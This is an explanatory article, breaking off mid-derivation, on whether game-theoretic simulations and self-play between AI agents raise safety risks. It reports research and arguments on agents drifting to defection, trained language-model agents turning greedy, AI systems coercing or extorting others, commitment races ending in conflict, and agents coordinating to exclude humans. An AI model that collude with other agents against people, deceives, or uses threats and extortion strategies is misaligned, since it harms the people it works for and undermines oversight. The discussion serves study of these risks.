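# Why simulating strategic interaction between AI agents is sometimes seen as a safety risk

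## Simulated games between learning agents

Simulations of strategic interaction between AI agents are computer experiments in which two or more programs act in a shared environment and each program's result depends on what the others do. Researchers use them to study how such programs compete, bargain, cooperate and collude. The programs in older experiments were mostly small neural networks that started with no knowledge. Many recent experiments use language-model agents, which are large language models (the systems behind chatbots) set up to take actions. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this research reduces the danger from advanced AI or adds to it.

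### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists call any situation of this kind a game. To describe one they list the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player gets under every combination of actions. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives it these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

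| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. The only one in this game is mutual defection, where a player who switched to cooperation would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and get 5 instead of 3. If only one player cooperates, that player could also defect and get 1 instead of 0. Both players therefore get 1 in equilibrium, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

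That makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines such a dilemma by four conditions. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (3 against 1) and more than cooperating alone (3 against 0). Two rounds of mutual cooperation must yield more than taking turns exploiting each other (6 against 5). Players must also have a reason to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator yields 5 rather than 3) or fear (cooperating with a defector yields 0 rather than 1). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. It is also a mixed-motive setting, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, unlike chess, where one side's win is the other's loss.

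### Why two learners drift to defection

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several such agents in a shared environment. The simplest method is to let each agent learn independently, treating the others as part of the environment.

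Put two such learners into the Prisoner's Dilemma and suppose that the other player cooperates with probability *q*. Cooperating then earns 3*q* on average, and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*). The gain from defecting is the difference:

2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*

The gain from defecting is at least 1, whatever *q* is. A learner that tries both actions gets more reward from defecting, so it cooperates less often. The other learner does the same, so *q* falls too. As *q* falls, the gain shrinks from 2 towards 1, but the rewards still favor defection, so both learners keep moving towards it. This can happen without either learner understanding the game or intending harm.

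Both players earn less as cooperation declines. If each cooperates with probability *p*, each earns 1 + 3*p* − *p*² on average, which is 3 when both always cooperate, 2.25 when both cooperate half the time and 1 when both always defect. Yet the player who cooperates less always earns more than the other. Garrido-Merchán works through a case in which one player cooperates half the time and earns 1.375, while the other cooperates a quarter of the time and earns 2.625.

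The argument covers only agents that play a single round or cannot react to what happened earlier. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player can punish defection in the next round, as tit-for-tat does by copying the other's last move, so defecting now can lower later payoffs. Learners may or may not find such strategies. In the model of *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of selfish learners ends either in unconditional defection or in stable cooperation close to the social optimum, and differences in how fast individuals learn can determine which. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers work in which learners sustained cooperation by repeating a move after a good result and switching after a bad one, but defection took over when they became short-sighted or ignored their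 experience. Simple learners therefore tend strongly toward defection, though memory and patience sometimes overcome this tendency.

Independent learning also assumes that each agent faces a fixed environment. As Garrido-Merchán points out, this is true only while the other agents stay the same, but during training they all change at once. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a kind of bounded rationality, since their agents do not reason about one another's learning.

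### Theory, training and testing

Work on such games comes in three kinds, and the risks differ because different things exist at the end of each.

In theoretical work, a researcher writes down a game and a learning rule for idealised players, then proves or computes where the learning process ends up. The model of learners with different learning rates is an example. This work doesn't produce an agent that could do anything outside the equations.

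In training studies, agents play a game and the rewards change how they behave. An early and much simplified example is Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues built at DeepMind. Two agents move around a small grid and collect apples, which are worth a reward of 1 each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gets any reward for this. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

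To find out what sort of game this was, the team then matched agents from the peaceful worlds against agents from the aggressive ones and averaged the rewards into a two-by-two table like the one above. Where the table showed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents attacked because it was a way to get more apples, not because anyone had told them to.

Language models might be expected to behave better, because they are trained on a great deal of human text and then carefully post-trained. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests this expectation with a training experiment that is fairly typical of current work. The experiment uses three two-player games. The first is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with its name removed and the actions relabelled A and B because the models' training data probably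 included descriptions of the game. In the second, the agents divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. Each agent states how many of each item it wants, and if the claims exceed what is available, the program divides the items in proportion to the claims. The third, Trust-and-Split, uses only coins. Each player holds a private hand that determines how much the coins are worth to it, and each sends one message before making its claim.

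An invented example shows why dividing items is a dilemma. There are ten hats, worth 10 each to Ann and 1 each to Bob, and ten books with the values reversed. If each claims only the items they value more, both get 100. If both claim everything, each gets five hats and five books, worth 55. If Ann claims everything while Bob claims only the books, she gets 105 and he gets 50. These four payoffs rank in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

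The researchers ran several open-source language models through many complete games. After each batch, the training program compared an agent's total reward in one game with its average in other games with the same random starting conditions, then made choices that led to above-average rewards more likely. The program scored each agent only on its own reward. Under this ordinary reward training, the models lost their cooperative habits, and average rewards settled at the level of greedy play in all three games.

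The same team then tried to correct this drift with an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses actions for their effect on how another agent learns. When things have recently gone well for the agent, the algorithm strengthens actions that also help its partner, and when they have gone badly, it weakens those actions. Agents trained this way cooperated with cooperators and punished greedy players, and a greedy learner trained against a frozen copy of such an agent could not exploit it. The result shows that the drift can be corrected in small two-player games, but not whether it can be corrected in larger settings.

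Other studies train social skill directly. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models learned from full games of Avalon, in which some players hide their roles. The models became particularly good at working out those roles from the public discussion and at predicting other players' next actions. Different rewards changed their behaviour in different ways.

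Testing does not change the agent. The researcher describes the rules to an already trained language model, asks for a move, reports the result, and repeats this each round. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses two versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one in which both players know the number of rounds and one in which the number is arbitrary. The difference matters because nobody can punish a defection in a known last round. Two players who both see this have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

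Piche and colleagues included a test of this kind as well. They took GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ran it with little reasoning effort and let it play against agents that ordinary training had made greedy. The model cooperated too readily and the greedy agents exploited it. It was a 2025 model on a low setting, so the result is poor evidence about stronger systems. As an example of the method it is clear enough. The researchers came away with a record of moves and payoffs and a known weakness, and GPT-OSS-120B itself was no more capable and no greedier than before. (Its opponents, of course, had come out of training.)

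### What the research produces

The most obvious products of this research are findings, such as the link between scarce apples and aggression. It also produces algorithms like Advantage Alignment and environments like Gathering and Trust-and-Split, which anyone can reuse with other agents and for other aims. Training studies leave trained models. Tests leave transcripts of what agents wrote and did, and training studies can too.

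It matters which kind of agent a project shares. A network trained only on the game Gathering is useless outside it, but a language model trained on bargaining games keeps all its other abilities and carries whatever it learned in the games into other uses. Piche and colleagues stored what their agents had learned as small sets of adjustments to an existing model, so many versions take up little storage. They also released all of their code, which another group can use to repeat either the remedy or the part of the work in which the models become greedy.

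### Cooperative AI and the worry about it

Much of this research is called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers had spent too much of their effort on contests like chess, Go and poker. The great majority of the 144 distinct games that two players with two actions each can face contain some common interest. But they found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

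Cooperative AI overlaps with alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its users or developers intend, but it addresses conflicts that can remain even when each system is aligned. If two companies each owned a perfectly obedient system, both systems could still defect, because each serves its own company. Dafoe and colleagues therefore take the agents' preferences as given and study how agents with different preferences can cooperate.

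The skills this calls for are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or harmful ends. An agent that can work out what others want can make them a fair offer, but it can also find out what they fear. The paper that set out the field of cooperative AI lists exclusion, collusion and coercion among the field's possible downsides. In the post *Cooperative AI*, a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds such work, recalls that the abilities the field aims to develop sounded dangerous on first reading, and still thinks they are. The writer defends the work on the grounds that others are developing these abilities anyway, so the field should study them and try to advance the beneficial uses while holding back the harmful ones. This is a form of differential development, which means trying to advance protective technology sooner than the technology that creates the risk.

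Critics worry that games between learning agents produce dangerous abilities sooner than they would otherwise appear, and that agents that get good at coordinating with each other may coordinate against people. Defenders reply that AI systems will meet in the world whether or not anyone has studied what happens when they do, and that a failure does far less damage in a simulation than in a market or a power grid. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for building and testing their systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and calls for more multi-agent tests and open-ended simulations. Both positions can be partly right, since the same experiment may reveal a failure and train an agent to be better at causing it.

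The worry is almost as old as the field. Dafoe and colleagues had a first draft of their paper in August 2019 and finished it in December 2020. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) announced Andrew Critch and David Krueger's report on AI research and existential safety on 30 May 2020. Critch (2020), *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, followed on 19 November, and Richard Ngo published *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* in early 2021.

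## Does competition between agents speed up general capability?

The broadest worry about this research is that competition makes agents more capable in general, which would bring forward the powerful systems that safety researchers want more time to prepare for. For this to happen, agents would have to keep meeting new problems as they compete, and learn skills that are useful outside the game. Developers would also have to gain something from the published research that they would not soon have had anyway.

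### How self-play keeps the opponent at the right level

Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. In the simplest version, the same network plays both sides of a game, and the training program then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The updated network plays both sides of the next game, so the agent's opponent can also do whatever the agent has just learned.

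An agent that trains against a copy of itself wins about half its games however good it becomes, so the results stay informative. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent wins with probability *p*. Training compares each result with the average, and the variance of the results is 4*p*(1 − *p*). That is 1 when the agent wins half its games, about 0.2 when it wins 95 per cent of them, and zero when it always wins or always loses. A beginner who only plays a grandmaster, for example, loses every game and can't tell from the results which moves were better than others.

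Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, built a general argument on this. They imagine Go with only one player, who places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best plan is to line the edge, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes it a game that people have been playing for millennia. They call the process an autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard challenges that arises because the other agents keep improving. Researchers had been building new simulated worlds to give their agents something new to learn, and this had become a bottleneck. Autocurricula appealed to Leibo and colleagues because nobody has to design the problems if each agent's progress sets a problem for the others.

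Competition can fail to make agents more capable, as rock-paper-scissors shows. An agent that always plays rock, trained against a copy of itself, switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but after three updates the agent is where it started. The usual remedy is to keep old versions and train against a mixture of them. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, every move wins, loses and draws equally often, so the agent gains nothing by switching to counter the latest version.

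That stops the cycling, but it doesn't give the agent anything new to learn. Leibo and colleagues expect self-play in any game with few strategies to settle near an equilibrium. In Go and chess, however, self-play did seem to keep producing new ideas. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, rediscovered several standard sequences that human experts use, then dropped some of them for new ones.

An autocurriculum is therefore only as rich as the game, and the DeepMind team doubted that it would be enough even in a rich game. The same mechanism applies to other animals, which have competed with each other throughout their evolution without accumulating anything like human technology. The team attributes the difference to humans' unusually long cultural memory, which lets them build on old inventions instead of losing and rediscovering them.

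### The route from games to general AI

Ngo puts more weight on competition. The first claim in his *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* is that multi-agent training is one of the most likely ways to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking). He argues mainly from human evolution, in which rivals gave our ancestors challenges of about the right difficulty, cooperation led to language, and sharing ideas let knowledge accumulate. He adds that autocurricula were crucial for AlphaGo and for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. He didn't believe all eight claims were true as stated, and a commenter who found them all sensible was less convinced by this one.

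His earlier post *Multi-agent safety* describes how this might happen. Agents in a large simulated world compete for something unimportant, such as virtual food. To get more of it, they might work out the simulated physics, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. Researchers could then adapt these general skills to real jobs with only a little extra training, much as a person can learn a trade in a few years.

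The post also contains the best evidence against the claim. Ngo concedes in a footnote that the agents that did so well at Go and StarCraft did not seem to have very general skills. He thought the system closest to his picture was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned by predicting text, without opponents. He also allows that a complex environment could challenge a single agent much as rivals could. The argument from evolution has the problem Leibo and colleagues raised, that many species competed but only one built a civilisation.

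A defender could answer that human text is a product of competition and cooperation, so a model that learns from it benefits from them indirectly. That may well be right, but new simulated competition would then have less to add. The useful question today is how much it adds to a model that has already learned from text.

### Self-play with language models

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach. Nobody had rewarded the agents for using tools. These were small networks in a world of movable boxes, so the experiment is much better evidence that competition creates new problems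 for agents to solve than that their solutions are useful elsewhere.

With language models, researchers can test usefulness directly, because the same network that plays the game can also be tested on maths. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses a three-card deck), and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. All three are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. This training included no maths problems. The researchers then tested the model on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

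The method only worked with a correction for the advantage of some playing positions, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. The program keeps a running average of the results for each game and position, and subtracts it from each new result. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and their maths score fell from 35 to 12 per cent, so self-play can evidently reduce general skill too.

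For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The average benchmark scores, in per cent, were these:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
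| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three "Base" models, trained mainly to predict text, gained 8 to 10.5 points. Llama, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained in reasoning, gained 1.4. This suggests that much of the improvement came from getting base models to use abilities they already had. Imitation alone produced more than half of the smallest model's gain.

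The game results support the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, presumably because it often failed to give a valid move. After training on all three games, it won 59.5 per cent of its matches against Gemini, averaged over six games. An instruction-tuned model without this game training won 57.6 per cent.

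There is better evidence that the changing opponent matters. Models that trained against a fixed opponent gained less on the benchmarks than the self-play model, and training against random moves led to collapse. One model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, by which time it had found weaknesses to exploit. Throughout training, the self-play model won between 50 and 52 per cent of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of continued learning, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about 50 per cent against its recent self, so the benchmark scores are more convincing evidence.

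The team also looked for habits that carried over from the games to maths, using GPT-4.1 to classify 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. Shared habits could plausibly explain how poker helps with algebra, but these results don't rule out that another kind of training would have produced the same habits.

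### Replication and controls

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, the game-trained model scored 45 per cent, compared with 50 for the untrained model. The original paper had reported 61.6 for the trained model and 42.4 for the untrained one. On Minerva, another maths test, a large gain reappeared, from 24.3 to 42.3.

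The failure on AMC-23 is only limited evidence against the original result. The new scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests a single attempt at each of 40 problems. If so, the gap is 18 correct answers against 20. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, averaged 32 attempts per problem. Feng's team also had a competing method to present, which may have influenced their comparison. Still, the original 10-point gain is not settled.

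Feng and colleagues think that rewarding wins is a problem because it reinforces any reasoning that happened to win. A model that recalls that a king beats a queen gets the same credit as one that lists the cases and works out the expected value, but only the second habit helps in mathematics. Their method has GPT-4 grade how abstract the reasoning in a game is and whether it develops from turn to turn, and adjusts the reward accordingly. Scores on AMC-23 rose to 60 per cent. But because a stronger model graded the reasoning, the improvement doesn't show what competition can do by itself.

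*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative controls. The researchers had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games and a second model program the same rules independently, discarding any game on which the two versions disagreed. Qwen3-32B then played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its play and reasoning. As controls, other copies of the smaller models learned from the same teacher and the same amount of text, but on SPIRAL's three games or on ordinary reasoning problems.

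Qwen3-4B-Base started at 45.5 per cent across 13 benchmarks. Training it to copy a stronger model raised the score to 60.6 with SPIRAL's games, 60.8 with ordinary problems and 62.5 with the new games. When the researchers kept the moves but removed the reasoning, the score dropped to 28.8. Most of the gain evidently came from the stronger model's written reasoning, and reasoning about poker helped about as much as reasoning about anything else. Self-play then added another 2.4 points. Across the four models in the study, it added between 0.3 and 2.8.

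Transfer also varied between models. Mistral-Nemo, an open model, reached 53.7 per cent when trained to copy solutions to ordinary problems and 47.9 per cent when trained to copy the new games. Training on SPIRAL's three games made it slightly worse.

These figures probably understate what self-play can do on its own, since the models had already made the easy gains through copying. The comparison is also a little unfair to games because people had to supply the answers to the ordinary problems, whereas a game program determines the winner automatically. Developers running short of good problems may be drawn to games mainly because they provide more problems without needing people to supply the answers.

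Even so, the gains from any fixed set of games are limited. Li and colleagues found that with the number of recorded games held constant, scores rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23. More recordings of the same games stopped helping after about 1,000. Liu and colleagues also saw their gains level off with longer training. As with one-player Go, though less severely, small games eventually stop producing gains, and someone has to supply new ones. Autocurricula were supposed to remove the need for that work, but *GameSmith* has a language model do it instead.

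In another branch of self-play, one model sets problems and another solves them, and both improve without playing board games or bargaining. *Search Self-play* (2025) cites similar work in mathematics, programming and following instructions, and adds a search tool so that the problem-setter can use information the model doesn't already have. This is closer to what AI companies sell, and it draws little on the study of social dilemmas.

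The evidence supports a modest version of the acceleration argument. Competition in language games can add general skill to small open models, mostly those with little other training. The experiments don't show whether it would add anything to the largest systems. Researchers also chose these zero-sum games to improve reasoning, so the results are poor grounds for objecting to a study of how agents keep promises, for example. The two kinds of research sometimes overlap, though. *SPIRAL* lists the Cooperative AI Foundation among its funders, along with DARPA, the American military research agency.

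### Critch's argument about deployment

Critch's objection would hold even if games never made a model better at mathematics, because multi-agent reinforcement learning could still make it easier to run many agents together. He thinks its most likely use is to help companies deploy "fleets of rapidly interacting machines" that might endanger society. He scored the field 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, by which he means preventing AI risks comparable to human extinction. He thought the most helpful projects would probably be those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since conflict between fleets could harm bystanders. But he worried that these too might help machines cooperate to the exclusion of humans.

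The number of operations is part of the problem. Elsewhere in the same post, he considers any AI operation that happens a million times. To be just 55 per cent sure that none of them causes a disaster, one has to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each, because 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55. This calculation treats failures as independent. Copies of one model would tend to fail in the same situations, so a real deployment might go longer without failures and then have many at once.

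He gave the field 6 out of 10 for educational value, because researchers see for themselves how hard it is to get many agents to behave well. He expected most existential risk from AI to come from the complexity of multi-agent systems and from people underestimating that complexity. On this view, researchers can learn a lot from these experiments even if the published methods do little good.

Critch calls his scores entirely subjective, and his low score for game research is less specific to games than it seems. He gave only 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which trains systems on what people want and is central to much alignment research. His reason was similar. Preference learning helps companies release products sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on rules. Anyone who rejects game research for this reason has to explain why it doesn't also rule out much alignment work. The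 argument won't persuade someone who thinks safer products are worth having sooner, whether it is applied to games or to preference learning.

### Would developers do it anyway?

The common reply to both arguments is that companies will build these skills whatever safety researchers do. Critch's forecast supports this reply. In 2020 he rated the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning at 4 out of 10 and expected it to fall to 0 by 2030, partly because the field is a useful source of curricula for learning algorithms.

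History also supports this, since companies did not depend on universities for self-play. IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon used it in the 1990s. DeepMind built AlphaGo and published the autocurriculum paper, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents. Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a planning algorithm to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level.

The prover-verifier game is a clearer case of borrowing. It came from academic research, and OpenAI researchers applied it to language models in 2024. One model writes solutions and another checks them, with the aim of making the solutions easier to follow. All of these were research projects, though, and they don't show that a company used the method in a flagship product. Liu and colleagues name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the recent breakthroughs in reasoning, and they describe the approach behind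 both as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs no second player. The commercial practice closest to game research may be training a model to divide work among subagents that share a goal. A company could also have added competitive self-play to a current model without announcing it. Developers publish so little about how they train their largest models that the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that they don't use it.

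The argument that AI companies would do this work anyway depends on how soon they would do it, which could be next month or in ten years. One *SPIRAL* run took about 25 hours on eight high-end GPUs, so a company that wanted the result would probably run the experiment before long. But the team released its code in 2025, and by October 2026 Feng's group had built on that code and Li's had extended its games, both reporting better results. Publication clearly sped up those groups' work, though nobody can say that it sped up a frontier developer's.

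If somebody else would have written a paper anyway, writing it does little good as well as little harm. A safety researcher who relies on this defence therefore needs a project that companies would not have carried out themselves, and differential development is relevant to choosing one.

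## Skills that serve both cooperation and coercion

A project could make agents better at coercion without adding to their general capability. Dafoe and colleagues, who define coercion as trying to get something from another party through threats or force, raise this worry about the field they were proposing. They expect that an agent learning to cooperate may learn to coerce as a by-product. *Back-fire Risks*, a page from the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, extends the point to essentially every skill that gives an agent influence over what others learn, do or believe. Some of these skills are more useful for coercion than others, so the argument is easier to judge one skill at a time.

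### Understanding others

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers each choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers problem C, and the other is happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know about the preference, he may choose D, and both lose the collaboration. Once he knows, he chooses C and both are better off.

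The same knowledge would let him threaten to work on D unless his colleague does most of the writing. He could judge how much to ask for because he knows how badly she wants to collaborate. According to the Foundation's page, theory of mind is also useful for manipulation and deception.

Better understanding can also damage cooperation when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that some people decide against cooperating when they have time to think about what others might do. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes something similar in artificial agents. In its repeated social dilemma, moves sometimes go wrong by accident, and each agent estimates whether the other meant to defect. If a run of accidents convinces one agent that the other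 is hostile, it retaliates. That first retaliation is a mistake, but the other agent correctly concludes that it was deliberate and retaliates in turn. From then on, the agents read each other accurately, and this keeps the conflict going. Against tit-for-tat, which has no beliefs about intentions, the same accidents disrupted cooperation only temporarily.

### Communication

Talking helps most when nobody has a reason to lie. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, both get 1 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets −1.2. A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability *q* expects 2.2*q* − 1.2 from hunting stag, which is better than hunting hare only if *q* is above about 55 per cent. If each thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of choosing stag,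 both will hunt hare. If one of them announces "stag", the other can believe it, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by lying.

Because negotiators can gain by lying, an agent has to send messages that others believe are honest and tell honest messages from deceptive ones. A swindler needs both skills too, so training agents to negotiate will tend to develop skills that are also useful for swindling.

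Dafoe and colleagues suggest that cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, may still favour cooperation, because an agent that does badly by listening can stop listening. This offers some protection in a repeated game with visible scores, but much less when the victim of a deception never finds out. Their other suggestions, such as reputation systems and trusted hardware that can verify what an agent observed, are more promising here because they make honest claims easier to check without making lies more convincing.

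### Commitment and the race to commit first

The researcher who threatens to work on D would lose the collaboration too if he followed through, so his colleague may not believe him. For the threat to work, he needs a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe he will carry out.

Commitments can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets a payoff of 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A threat has the same form, because the agent making it commits to treating the other worse if the other doesn't comply. An agent that can bind itself to a conditional promise can therefore usually bind itself to a threat.

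The game of Chicken shows both uses in one move. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Dafoe and colleagues give these payoffs:

| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Drive straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each drives straight half the time. Swerving and driving straight both earn 0.75 on average against such an opponent, so neither driver can gain by changing strategy. They crash in a quarter of their games.

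If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, he does best to swerve, because he gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by crashing. She gets 1.5. Her commitment prevents crashes and raises their combined payoff from 1.5 to 2, but it lowers his payoff from 0.75 to 0.5.

If both drivers can do this, the benefit disappears. Suppose that each has to decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other does, and that two drivers who both keep their wheels play as before:

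| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Commit** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, with less to gain from holding back. When both drivers follow the same equilibrium strategy, each commits with probability 0.6, because waiting and committing then both earn 0.6 on average. They now crash in 40 per cent of games, up from 25 per cent, and each earns less than when neither could commit. Drivers who could agree in advance on which of them commits would avoid this. Dafoe and colleagues expect gains in coercive skill to largely cancel out when both sides make them, but in this example both sides end up worse off.

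Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could get into commitment races. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, which means committing before it has thought the matter through. In his example, two systems decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of a fair division. When they meet years later, each mistakes the other's reasonable offer for bullying, and they go to war. He thinks the danger is greater for AI than for people because a program might bind itself simply by changing its own code.

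Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that a sensible agent wouldn't reward early commitments. Suppose he and another agent are dividing $10, he thinks $5 each is fair, and the other agent has committed to demanding $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other agent would get a little under $5 on average, less than if it had asked for $5. About one such deal in six would fail and leave both with nothing, but the policy removes the reason to race to commit first. Kokotajlo agreed that agents who reason like this would probably be safe, but said he wasn't confident that the systems people actually build would do so. The question is still open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed a solution in April 2025, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

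The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, warns in its own research agenda that insights into credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. It also says that naive use of idealised models of rationality may do more harm than good, as critics have argued happened when Cold War strategists applied formal methods. A correct theory of commitment could help someone who wants to make threats, while a wrong one could lead well-meaning people to rely on threats they shouldn't have made. Publishing the Chicken calculation above is unlikely to do either, because the idea is decades old. A practical method for one AI system to prove to another that it will carry out a threat would be riskier to publish.

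Some ways of committing are safer than others. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments needing everyone's consent, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation over coercion, since few people would agree to be threatened. The Center's agenda notes that the law already makes this distinction. Courts enforce contracts, but a person generally can't make a threat binding by asking to be locked up if he doesn't carry it out. Researchers who build commitment tools for AI agents could apply the same restriction.

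### Punishment

Many commitments work only because breaking them brings a penalty. According to the Foundation's page, social norms can't function among agents that have no way to impose sanctions. Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about contracts, in which each party agrees in advance to be penalized for a breach.

For example, suppose a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Defecting against this player gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so it is worth continuing to cooperate.

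The same punishment can also enforce an unfair arrangement. The player could insist that the other cooperate every round while she defects every second round, and threaten permanent defection if he refuses. He would alternate between 3 and 0, averaging 1.5, while she would average 4. Endless mutual defection would give him only 1 per round, so he does better to give in if the game goes on long enough. An agent that has learned to punish can enforce a fair or an unfair arrangement, depending on what it demands.

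### Extortion and generosity in the same family

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that simple strategies can force an unfair division on an opponent in the repeated game, which theorists had generally assumed was impossible. The player using such a strategy needs to remember only the last round, and the opponent doesn't need to be told of the demand or understand the threat.

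One of these strategies gives the extortioner three times the opponent's share of the gains. With the usual payoffs, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only she cooperated, 7/26 after only the opponent did, and 0 after both defected.

To see why this works, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the shares of rounds, over a long game, with each of these results in the same order. The extortioner cooperates in a share *a* + *b* of the rounds. Working from the previous round's result gives the same share as 11*a*/13 + *b*/2 + 7*c*/26. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 26 gives

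4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*

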